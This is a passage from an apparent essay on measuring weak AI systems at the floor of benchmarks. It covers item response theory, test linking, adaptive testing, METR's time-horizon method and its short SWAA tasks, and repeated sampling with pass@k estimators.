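| 2 | about 1 in 100 billion |
| 4 | 2.7% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

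The probability keeps rising as d grows, and the other answers don't help estimate d, because they only place the strong systems relative to the hard items and the weak systems relative to the easy ones. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the distance is therefore infinite, for the same reason that the estimated ability of a system that fails every item is minus infinity. By the same 5% rule that gave the bound on pass rates, d is probably at least 4.2, but it could be 6 or 60.

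However many systems and items there are, the data give no finite estimate of the distance in difficulty between the easy and hard items if every system that passes a hard item also passes all the easy ones. A prior on the difficulties would make the distance finite, but the prior would then determine its size. To get a finite estimate from the data, the tester needs at least one system that passes a hard item and fails an easy one. A single such system gives a very imprecise estimate, so the tester usually needs several.

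If no such system exists, the tester can add items of intermediate difficulty and link the sets in steps. Each link adds error, so four independent links with a standard error of 0.3 each give a total distance with a standard error of 0.6.

### Extending tests of children downwards

Psychologists faced this problem with early intelligence tests. In 1905, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test for children aged 3 to 13, with tasks for each age. A child's result was the age level of the tasks the child could complete. As Moses recounts, Louis Thurstone showed in 1925 how to put all these tasks on one continuous scale. He found the questions "unduly bunched at certain ranges and rather scarce at other ranges", which had been hard to see when each age had its own tasks.

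PISA for Development is a more recent example. The main PISA survey had few questions that could distinguish between its weakest readers. According to the OECD, the project improved the paper version of PISA to give more detailed measures of students at or below Level 2, the minimum level of proficiency, in reading, mathematics and science. In reading, a new Level 1c was for students who can understand short, simple sentences literally. Because the project adapted the existing tests, its results stayed comparable with those of the main survey.

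Ward (2018) reports that about 37,000 students took the school version, representing about one million 15-year-olds in Cambodia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Paraguay, Senegal and Zambia. Only about 23% of students in these countries reached the minimum level in reading, compared with 80% across the OECD, according to an OECD brochure (2018). The old questions alone would have given little detail about the other 77%, who fell in the range where the extra questions were meant to help.

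Many teenagers never took this test. Ward notes that on average only 43% of 15-year-olds in these countries had reached grade 7 and were eligible, and in Cambodia, Senegal and Zambia only around 30%. Those who had left school or fallen behind probably included many of the weakest readers. An easier test can't measure people who don't take it, and the same is true of AI benchmarks that leave out older or smaller models.

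The OECD therefore ran a separate assessment for young people outside the regular school group. It began with a short core test, and only those who passed went on to the main items. OECD's *Scaling and Population Modelling Methods for Cognitive Data* gives the numbers for five countries:

| Country | Sample | Passed the core test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guatemala | 1,749 | 1,208 | 69% |
| Honduras | 1,281 | 1,104 | 86% |
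| Panama | 2,055 | 1,448 | 70% |
| Paraguay | 1,002 | 500 | 50% |
| Senegal | 2,103 | 1,672 | 80% |

The core test spared people a long series of questions that they would probably fail, but it left 2,258 of the 8,190 people in the sample with no results on the main items. This kind of scaling also needs a lot of data. The chapter reports a target average of 650 responses to each main item in each country, so that the item estimates would be stable. Few AI benchmarks have results from 650 different models.

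LaNA is a primary-school test designed to be easier than two international surveys, TIMSS for mathematics and PIRLS for reading. IEA, the association that runs all three, linked them in 2023 by giving pupils blocks of TIMSS and PIRLS questions as well as LaNA's own questions (IEA, 2025). Those blocks were already on the TIMSS and PIRLS scales, so the association could put LaNA on those scales too. It then added benchmarks below the previous lowest one.

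Testers who use the Early Grade Reading Assessment usually report a separate score for each part instead of putting all scores on one scale. This short oral test for children in their first years of school includes naming letters, sounding out letters and reading a passage aloud. A child who can't read any of the passage's words scores zero on that part but may still know some letters or sounds. Testers usually also report the share of children who scored zero on each part. With separate scores, they don't have to assume that knowing letters and reading a passage draw on one ability, but they can't tell how far a child who knows 20 letters is from one who reads 20 words.

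### Choosing questions near a model's level

A longer test wastes many questions on systems that are certain to pass or fail them. Adaptive testing avoids this by using each answer to choose the next question. If every Rasch item exactly matches the system's ability, 16 items are enough for a standard error of 0.5. With items at difficulty 0, A would need 89 and B would need 602. An adaptive test needs somewhat more than 16 because the tester doesn't know the system's ability at the start.

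In Fluid Benchmarking, a method from Hofmann and colleagues, every model starts with the same question. The program estimates the model's ability from its answers so far, then picks the remaining question that would give the most information about a model of that ability. The next question is usually easier after a wrong answer and harder after a right one.

The researchers tested the method on six language models, each at between 61 and 94 points during training. Early in training, a model predicts words almost at random. On the HellaSwag test, the program gave the earliest versions of one model, OLMo1-7B, very easy questions and later versions harder ones. No fixed set of 50 questions would have suited both the earliest and the latest versions.

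The researchers also applied IRT to randomly chosen questions to see how much of the improvement came from the choice of questions. Noise here means how much a model's score jumps between neighbouring points in training, relative to its overall change. Rank error is the average distance between a model's predicted rank and its actual rank on a related benchmark.

| Method | Noise, 10 questions | Noise, 500 questions | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 questions |
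|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 29.0 | 10.2 | 20.0 | 9.1 |
| IRT on random questions | 18.2 | 10.9 | 14.1 | 8.4 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 4.9 | 10.1 | 8.3 |

Choosing questions adaptively halves the noise in a 500-question test but barely changes the rank error. The method is most useful when the tester can run only a few questions. In 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, it also selected a mislabelled question only about once in 100 tests, while random selection picked one in nearly every test.

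Near the floor, an adaptive test depends on having easy enough questions in its pool. If the easiest ones are at difficulty 0, the test will give those to B, and B will fail almost all of them.

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation tries to solve this by writing new questions. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, applied it to four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following detailed instructions, and resisting pressure to agree with the user. It works in four steps:

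1. Nine reference models answer each question in a bank 40 times. The researchers keep a question only if at least one of the models passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, and fit a Rasch model to the results.
2. A new model takes an adaptive test from this bank.
3. If its estimated ability is outside the range of the nine models, a search program creates new questions. It combines a basic request with up to a few "skills", which are changes that make the request harder, such as a length limit or a role-play frame. A question with a pass rate of p earns a reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, so the program learns to produce questions that the new model passes about half the time.
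4. The nine reference models answer the new questions, which puts these questions on the old scale. The researchers then estimate the new model's ability again.

The researchers tried this on five new models. Of the 20 combinations of model and behaviour, seven were outside the range of the reference models, and the researchers completed the extension for six. The only one of the six below the range was Falcon-H1R-7B on harmless requests that look harmful, where the reference models' abilities ranged from −1.27 to 0.81. The short adaptive test put Falcon at −1.81, and the full bank of 299 questions put it at −2.20. With 48 new questions added, the short test gave −2.34 and the full bank gave −2.22.

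The new questions corrected most of the short test's error, but the full bank had already placed Falcon correctly without them. Falcon was also less than one unit below the weakest reference model. The result is a weak test of what would happen to a system far below the scale.

Two features of the method could limit how easy the new questions can be. First, the skills only make requests harder, so the easiest possible question is a basic request with no skills added. Second, the reference models have to attempt the new questions too. The weakest reference model would have about a 70% chance of passing a question at difficulty −6 on all 40 attempts, and the stronger ones would have a higher chance. If all nine pass every time, the question has no finite difficulty. Wang and colleagues reasonably drop such questions, but this means that the reference models limit how far down the scale can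 go. Measuring very weak systems would require including some weak systems in the reference panel.

### Linking whole benchmarks through shared models

Researchers often have only a model's overall score on each benchmark, without its answers to individual questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, links benchmarks using these overall scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They note that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Two of OpenAI's strong reasoning models, o1 and o3, would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning. A chain of benchmarks between WinoGrande and FrontierMath lets researchers compare all four models.

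The formula looks like the two-parameter model, with whole benchmarks in place of items:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which works like an item's discrimination. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the capability of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is 1.60 and that of GPT-5 is 2.65.

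The data contain only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so Ho and colleagues left out every model with scores on three or fewer. They say the main practical limit is having enough models in common between benchmarks.

The link is weakest at the hard end. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1 and every model so far is far below its difficulty. A model 4 units below should score 1.8%, and a model 6 units below should score 0.2%. These scores are so close that it is hard to tell the two distances apart. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for those benchmarks are probably too high.

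The fitting method adds to this problem. It minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, so the gap between 0.1% and 1% counts for very little, even though the odds of success are about ten times higher at 1%. It also penalises large values, which keeps the estimates finite. If no models linked two groups of benchmarks, the penalty would still produce a distance between them, and the result would look like any other estimate.

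Guessing also makes weak models hard to measure. The curve runs from 0% to 100%, but WinoGrande has two answer options, so a system that guesses gets about 50%. Without a correction for guessing, the formula would give that system a capability of 0 on WinoGrande, although it has shown no ability. Ho and colleagues mention that a benchmark's scores can start above zero and that such limits would change what the difficulty value means.

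The single scale fits much of the data. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. The capability estimates also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so linking through shared models and linking through human completion times give broadly similar scales. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If a weak model scores above the floor only in its best subject, its overall capability will look too high.

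Using shared models also assumes that each model is run the same way on every benchmark. The software around the model often varied in the data that Epoch AI collected from other organisations. If a model took an easy benchmark with a simple prompt and a hard one with a full set of tools, the two benchmarks would look closer in difficulty than they are.

### When a shared item changes difficulty

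Linking through shared items has a similar weakness, because the same question can be harder in one version of a test than in another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) checked this on translated benchmarks, using MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. It tested just over 100 language models on each benchmark, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

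Questions can be harder overall in a language that the models handle less well. To allow for this, Dhar and colleagues used the questions whose difficulty ranks changed least between languages as anchors. They used these anchors to align each language's scale with the English one, then checked whether the remaining questions still differed in difficulty. Psychologists call such a difference differential item functioning.

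On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the tested Global MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shift was 1.14 units on the Rasch scale for MGSM and 1.50 for Global MMLU. For a model whose ability matched a question's difficulty, the shifts changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points across both tests, and by about 38 points on the questions with significant shifts. The problem was worst in Swahili, where 63% of the MGSM questions and 69% of the Global MMLU questions had shifted.

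The order of difficulty was more stable than the other item properties. On MGSM, agreement between the languages was 0.54 for difficulty under the Rasch model and 0.19 for discrimination under the two-parameter model, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical rankings. Science questions were also more stable than humanities and business questions. This suggests that testers should choose anchors carefully and check each one, instead of using any questions that appear in both tests.

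Translation is a larger change than most AI testers make, so these shifts may be larger than those between two English versions of a benchmark. They still give an idea of how many anchors a link might need. If each anchor shifts at random by an average of 1.14 units, and the shifts are normally distributed around zero, a link based on five anchors has a standard error of about 0.64, and a link based on 20 has one of about 0.32. B's standard error on the 40-item test was 0.50, so a five-anchor link would add more uncertainty than the test itself.

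More anchors help only if their difficulties shift in both directions. If a new harness makes every anchor one unit easier, the link will be wrong by one unit however many anchors the tester uses.

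## Did easier tasks make GPT-2 and GPT-3 measurable?

METR encountered a floor effect when it tried to measure how quickly the length of tasks that AI systems can complete had grown since 2019. Its tasks came mainly from two suites. HCAST contains software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take skilled people between about one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench contains seven research problems of about eight hours each. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, scored zero on both suites. GPT-3.5 solved about 1% of HCAST.

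With these tasks alone, the trend could not start before GPT-4 in March 2023. A first estimate from nine models from 2023 and 2024 gave a doubling time of about six months. But only two of the models were from 2023, and without them the doubling time was about three months. METR researcher Kinniment wrote in an online comment that METR built a set of easier tasks for this reason.

### Sixty-six tasks of a few seconds

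METR called the new suite Software Atomic Actions (SWAA). Each of its 66 tasks is a single step that programmers often have to do as part of longer work and that takes a person 1 to 30 seconds. In three of the five task families, the model chooses from a list the file that has a certain property, the team that should investigate an alert, or the action that a request calls for. In one task, for example, it must choose the file most likely to contain a password from credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe. In the other two families, the model completes a single word of code or does simple arithmetic.

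A team that writes easy tasks after seeing the models' answers could tune them towards a neat trend, even without meaning to. Kwa and colleagues therefore wrote the first 71 tasks without running any model on them, and developed the prompt on separate practice tasks. They then dropped the five tasks that more than one human test-taker had failed.

METR's usual method of timing people adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which is far too much for a two-second task. So METR employees did the SWAA tasks in a custom web app, which started the clock after they read the general instructions and stopped it when they answered. METR timed each multiple-choice task four times and each fill-in task three times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.

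### From success rates to a time horizon

METR models the chance p that an AI system completes a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

A system's odds of success on a task are (h/t)^β, where t is the time the task takes people, h is the system's 50% time horizon and β is its slope. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so the system succeeds half the time.

The formula looks like the two-parameter IRT model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Because the difficulty comes from how long humans take, a system's horizon doesn't depend on which other systems took the test. The slope varies by system instead of by task, so there are fewer parameters when there are many more tasks than systems.

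Knowing how long tasks take humans doesn't help measure a system that fails all of them. On HCAST and RE-Bench alone, GPT-3's estimated time horizon would have approached zero seconds, which is equivalent to an ability of minus infinity.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope of the logistic curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so a ratio of one fifth implies a typical slope of about 0.86. At that slope, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by about 45%.

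SWAA separated the models that had tied at or near zero:

| Model | Solved on SWAA | Solved on HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% |

GPT-2 had a time horizon of 2 seconds, while o3, the strongest model in the paper, had one of 110 minutes. Across the leading models from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

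OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so their results come from substitutes that OpenAI advertised as equivalent. If the GPT-3 substitute is better than the 2020 model, the GPT-3 point on the trend is too high for its date.

### The zeros that METR filled in

GPT-2 can't read enough text at once to work with METR's harness for long tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task without running it, because the much more capable GPT-3 had scored zero. They report that removing these zeros has a negligible effect on the results.

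The formula, with a horizon of 2 seconds and a slope of 0.86, predicts that GPT-2 would solve 5% of one-minute tasks and 1.6% of four-minute tasks. Most HCAST tasks are longer than four minutes, so the curve already predicts near-total failure on them, and GPT-2's zeros there add little to the estimate. Its estimated horizon therefore depends almost entirely on SWAA, which has five kinds of question.

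GPT-3's zeros came from real attempts, but they may partly reflect the harness, which requires a model to write its commands in a set format to act on a long task. In one transcript, GPT-3 got the format wrong even after a reminder that spelled it out. Some of the easiest HCAST tasks ask for a simple fact from Wikipedia, and a model could fail those because of the format even if it were able to find the fact. On SWAA, the model only had to answer a prompt that included a few worked examples.

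### What guessing adds

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model can guess some SWAA answers correctly 25% of the time, but their formula sets the guessing parameter to zero. They say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and doesn't meaningfully change the results.

Guessing could have a large effect on GPT-2's horizon. If all 66 tasks had four options, GPT-2's score of 40% would mean that it could do 20% of the tasks and guessed on the rest, because 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40. At a slope of 0.86, its horizon would fall from 2 seconds to about 0.6. This overstates the effect, because two of the five task families have no options. If three fifths of the tasks had four options and GPT-2 were equally good at both kinds, its horizon would be about 1.2 seconds. GPT-3's horizon would fall by 43% in the first case and by about a quarter in the second.

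METR is right that the trend hardly changes. Going from 2 seconds to 110 minutes takes 11.7 doublings, and GPT-2 and o3 came out about 2,250 days apart, which gives one doubling every 192 days. If GPT-2's horizon were 0.6 seconds rather than 2, the figure would be about 169 days, and a line fitted to all the models would change less. The correction would also make early progress look faster, so guessing can't have produced the steep trend.

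### Few tasks between 15 seconds and four minutes

METR designed SWAA mainly to cover tasks that take 2 to 15 seconds. Few tasks in either suite take between 15 seconds and four minutes, which Kwa and colleagues say limits how well they can measure horizons in that range.

GPT-3.5 is the clearest case, with 95% on one suite and 1% on the other. If we treat these averages as its success rates on a single 5-second task and a single 30-minute task, a logistic curve through both points crosses 50% at about 50 seconds, where there are few tasks to check the estimate against. Changing the second point to a 10-minute task gives an estimate of 32 seconds, and changing it to a two-hour task gives 85 seconds.

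The shape of the curve also matters much more in the gap than within either suite. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that a system has a constant risk of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. The chance of success then halves with every extra stretch of task equal to the system's 50% horizon. Ord thinks this fits METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one free parameter instead of two. For a system with a horizon of 2 seconds, the two curves give these success rates:

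| Task length | METR's curve, slope 0.86 | Ord's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 64% | 71% |
| 5 seconds | 31% | 18% |
| 15 seconds | 15% | 0.6% |
| 1 minute | 5% | about 1 in a billion |
| 4 minutes | 1.6% | practically 0 |

The curves nearly agree at one second and differ by a factor of about 50 million at one minute. Ord notes that a suite mixing tasks with different failure rates would have a thicker tail than his simple curve, so the true difference is probably smaller. Still, GPT-2's score on SWAA is very weak evidence of how close it was to doing a one-minute task.

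Kwa and colleagues also point out that success rates jump between the suites, which a smooth curve can't fit. If SWAA tasks take about 5 seconds, GPT-3.5's score of 95% implies a horizon of about two and a half minutes at the typical slope. GPT-3.5 should then solve 40% of four-minute tasks and 6% of one-hour tasks, but its score on HCAST was 1%, well below those rates.

The change of harness is one possible cause. Another is the choice of tasks, since METR removed the SWAA tasks that people tended to fail. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on SWAA, but in only 286 of 558 on the two longer suites.

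The human times probably contain errors in both directions. On HCAST tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Without this overhead, the tasks would count as shorter, which would make GPT-3.5's failures on them even harder to explain. But METR ignores failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. In a post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) says that measured task lengths would increase if a failed attempt of X hours counted as evidence that the task takes longer than X, and estimates that different conventions for human times could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

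The suites also used different people. The human times for SWAA came from METR employees, while outside contractors did most of the HCAST tasks. If the contractors would have taken twice as long on SWAA, GPT-2's horizon would be 4 seconds instead of 2. That is a large error for one model but only one doubling out of nearly twelve.

### Does the later trend lead back to GPT-2?

The best check on SWAA is to leave it out and see whether the remaining data imply the same earlier trend. Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 using only HCAST and RE-Bench, and got a doubling time of 172 days. They conclude that this agrees with the 207 days for the full period, because the difference is within the margin of error.

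This check can catch only large errors. GPT-2 came out about 1,490 days before GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in METR's original data. Counting back from GPT-4 at one doubling every 172 days puts GPT-2's horizon at 0.8 seconds, compared with the 2 seconds METR measured. The recent doubling time is uncertain, though. On the original version of the test, METR's estimate for models since 2023 is 165 days, with a 95% interval of 129 to 211. Doubling times in that interval put GPT-2's horizon between 0.1 and 2.4 seconds, so the check would have ruled out a SWAA result of 20 seconds but not one of 0.2 seconds.

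The agreement is worse with newer data. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170 and runs on different testing software (METR, 2026). All 73 added tasks came from HCAST. METR remeasured 14 models, but not GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, because they would have needed major changes to the harness. It combined their old values with the new ones, and the doubling time of the combined trend remained 196 days.

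The values next to the join changed a lot, however. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval of 107 to 161. Extrapolating back from GPT-4's new horizon of 3.5 minutes at the new rate gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.08 seconds. Using the longest doubling time in the interval and the top of GPT-4's interval still gives only 0.7 seconds, so the recent trend no longer leads back to the 2 seconds that METR measured.

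There are at least two explanations. Progress may have sped up after 2023, which would make the recent trend a poor guide to 2019. Kwa and colleagues had already found that o3 was above the long-run trend. Or SWAA may place the oldest models too high relative to the models that can do HCAST tasks. It's impossible to tell from the scores which is right, because no model before GPT-4 did well enough on the longer tasks to get a usable horizon without SWAA.

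METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026. A penalty in the calculation had made every slope too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones (METR, 2026). Applying the correction to GPT-2 would therefore probably raise its horizon and slightly widen the mismatch. METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers models from before 2023 only under the original version of the test.

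### Criticism of the short tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, argues that the straight-line relation between task length and average success looks good only in the SWAA range. A commenter refitted the line without SWAA. The slope barely changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling of task length, but the share of variation that length explained (R²) fell from 0.83 to 0.51.

A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of lengths lowers R² even when the relation is real. If every task took 47 minutes, for example, length could explain none of the variation. This is a good answer to the fall in R², and the nearly unchanged slope also supports METR. Another of the reader's fits, an S-shaped curve free to level off at any height, is less favourable to METR. Fitted to the long tasks alone, it levelled off at a success rate of about 70% for very short tasks, compared with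 about 100% when SWAA was included. The 70% figure is poorly determined because the long tasks contain no data on very short ones, but the long tasks alone clearly don't predict the SWAA results.

The time a task takes people is also a weak guide to its difficulty within SWAA. The LessWrong commenter chelsea 1 calculated an R² of 0.27 for SWAA alone and 0.48 for HCAST alone. SWAA's narrower range of times explains part of the difference. But much of a two-second answer time is reading and clicking, so a question that takes 4 seconds may be no harder than one that takes 2. Human times can distinguish tasks that take seconds from tasks that take hours, but they are much less reliable for deciding whether GPT-2 belongs at 2 seconds or 4.

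Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the whole graph for using contrived tasks and for basing its human comparison on a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. The complaint about the sample applies strongly to SWAA, where all the test-takers were METR employees.

These problems mostly affect the oldest models. METR's March 2026 post found that dropping SWAA changed horizons by less than 10%, though its charts start with GPT-4.

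Adding short, easy tasks to a test can also distort the results of strong models. METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which raised its predicted success rate on very long tasks.

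### The same ability or a precondition?

METR chose the SWAA tasks because longer tasks require the same actions. Being able to do them is therefore plausibly a precondition for solving HCAST tasks, and the scores are consistent with this. Every model that took both suites and solved anything on HCAST scored at least 95% on SWAA. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the SWAA score rose by only 3 percentage points, while the HCAST score rose from 1% to 23%. Because the two suites distinguish between models over ranges of ability that barely overlap, the estimated difference in difficulty between them comes almost entirely from how long the tasks take humans.

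A single ability could produce the same pattern if long tasks are chains of short steps, as Ord suggests. A system that gets each 5-second step right 95% of the time would complete a four-minute task of 48 steps 8.5% of the time, and would almost never complete an hour-long task of 720 steps. To complete the hour-long task half the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. A test of 66 questions can't distinguish 98% accuracy from 99.9%. On this view, SWAA and HCAST both measure how reliably a system performs each step, but SWAA is too short to show the differences that decide success on long tasks.

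METR's records of failed attempts suggest that reliability on single steps isn't enough to complete multi-step tasks. Of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, 12 failed because the model kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the progress to better tool use and adaptation to mistakes. SWAA can't measure either skill because its one-step questions involve no tools and no earlier mistakes to recover from.

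SWAA is therefore best read as a test of a precondition for doing longer tasks. It gives good evidence that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 at short steps. GPT-3 scored 65% and GPT-2 scored 40% on the same 66 tasks, a difference of about three standard errors if the tasks are independent. It gives much weaker evidence that GPT-2 had a small amount of the ability that lets o3 do tasks of nearly two hours. Testing that would require multi-step tasks of about 15 seconds to four minutes, with text short enough for GPT-2 to read and no special command format to learn.

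## Can a finer score do the work of easier questions?

Easier tasks take work to write, and they may measure a different ability from the hard ones, as METR's one-step tasks probably do. A tester can instead keep the hard tasks and record more than whether each attempt succeeded. They can sample repeatedly until the system solves a task, record the probability that a model gives to the right answer, or give credit for part of a task. All three methods can separate systems that tie at zero, but only repeated sampling still measures success on the original task, and it is usually the most expensive.

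### Sampling until the model succeeds

A model that passes a task once in 5,000 attempts, on average, will almost always fail all of the first twenty. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes PassUntil, which fixes the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. A program checks each answer as the model produces it, and the test stops after r successes. If this takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is r/K.

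Suppose r is 2 and the second success comes on attempt 9,000. The estimated success rate is then 2/9,000, or 0.022%. On a task the model solves half the time, the same rule would stop after about four attempts, so most of the computing goes to the harder tasks.

The expected number of attempts needed to get r correct answers is r divided by the pass rate. For r = 2 and a pass rate of 1 in 5,000, that is 10,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped trying a question after about 100,000 attempts. In a first trial, they tested four small open models on questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests. With up to 10,000 samples per question, the models got most questions right at least once.

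They then used these small pass rates to predict how well a larger model would do. They trained two series of models, from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters, and assumed that the pass rate depends on the number of parameters N as

pass rate = e^(−c × N^(−α)),

where c and α are constants that they estimated from the data. If this is right, a graph of log(−log(pass rate)) against log N is a straight line. Hu and colleagues fitted the line to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and extended it to the 2.4-billion model. They did this once for the average pass rate on each test and once for each question separately:

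| Test | Actual pass rate | Predicted from averages | Predicted by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

HumanEval contains short programming problems. In Date Understanding, the model works out a date from a short text, and in Emoji Movie it names a film from a row of emojis.

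The 0.05% error in the first row, which the abstract highlights, is probably so small partly by luck. The measured 5.990% is based on one or two successes per question, so it is itself likely to be off by much more than 0.05%. On Emoji Movie, the prediction by question was 19% too high, which is still a small error for pass rates of a few in a thousand. A more important limit is that the predicted model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest one used in the fit, and Hu and colleagues say they have not extended the method to models of 10 billion parameters or more.

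The formula also failed on another set of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns. On five of them, the pass rate rose faster with model size than the formula allows, so extending the line would have given predictions that were too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 samples for each of 20 questions, so PassUntil had lowered the floor a long way but not removed it. After two million failures, the 95% upper bound on a model's average pass rate for those questions was about 1.5 in a million.

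### How much one or two successes can show

An estimate based on one or two successes is very rough. For a rare success, the 90% interval for the pass rate depends on r and K as follows:

| Successes r | Lower end | Upper end | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05/K | 3.0/K | 58 |
| 2 | 0.36/K | 4.7/K | 13 |
| 10 | 5.4/K | 15.7/K | 2.9 |

In the example with two successes in 9,000 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 1,900. That range is narrow enough to tell apart two models whose pass rates differ by a factor of 100, but not two that differ by a factor of two.

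The estimate r/K is also too high on average, because an early success raises it more than a late one lowers it. If the true rate is 1 in 5,000, the average estimate is about twice the true rate for r = 2 and 8.5 times the true rate for r = 1. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this error, which is proportionally largest for the hardest questions. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the error when r is at least 2.

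Later work often reports pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a pass rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A tester who has run n attempts and seen c successes could put c/n into that formula, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows in simulations that this gives a biased result. It uses an estimator from the 2021 paper that introduced HumanEval:

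pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c failures) / (ways to choose k of all n attempts).

With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the simple formula gives 41% and the corrected one gives 1 − 126/252 = 50%. Neither formula helps when there are no successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the corrected estimate is then zero for every k.

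*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to predict how pass@k grows with k from a fixed number of samples. It cites work on rare events showing that relative error matters, as well as how often a confidence interval contains the true value. An error of one percentage point is small for a pass rate of 50%, but it makes an estimate useless when the true rate is 0.02%. To estimate that rate with a 95% margin of plus or minus half its value, a tester needs about 15 successes, which takes about 77,000 attempts. Narrowing the margin to a fifth of the rate takes about 96 successes and 480,000 attempts.

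Repeated sampling also needs an automatic checker that is practical to run on every sample. HumanEval has one because every problem comes with tests that a program can run. Grading 10,000 essays by hand to find a good one would be impractical.

The guessing rate must also be near zero, because lucky guesses would hide pass rates this small. Hu and colleagues restrict PassUntil to tests where random answers never pass. They removed films with common words as titles, such as "it", from Emoji Movie because a model could produce those titles by accident.

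Open questions can have the same problem if the answers are short. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck, which inflates pass@k and makes models harder to compare. It recommends keeping k between 2 and 32. That range is sensible for a mathematics problem whose answer is a small whole number. Lucky answers are less of a concern when a program must pass a thorough set of tests, so thousands of attempts can be informative.

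Even a genuine success rate of 1 in 5,000 shows only what the model does now. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that pass@k does not predict or limit what the model could do after more training. If a single success could do harm, that success may matter more than the average rate.

### Reading the probability of the right answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester can therefore give the model the question together with the right answer and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in that answer. The product is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer, and the tester can calculate it without waiting for the model to do so.

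To get bits per byte, the tester takes the base-2 logarithm of this probability, removes the minus sign and divides by the length of the answer in bytes:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the right answer) / number of bytes.

Each letter of the English alphabet takes one byte in UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Lower scores are better, and a model that is certain of the right answer scores zero.

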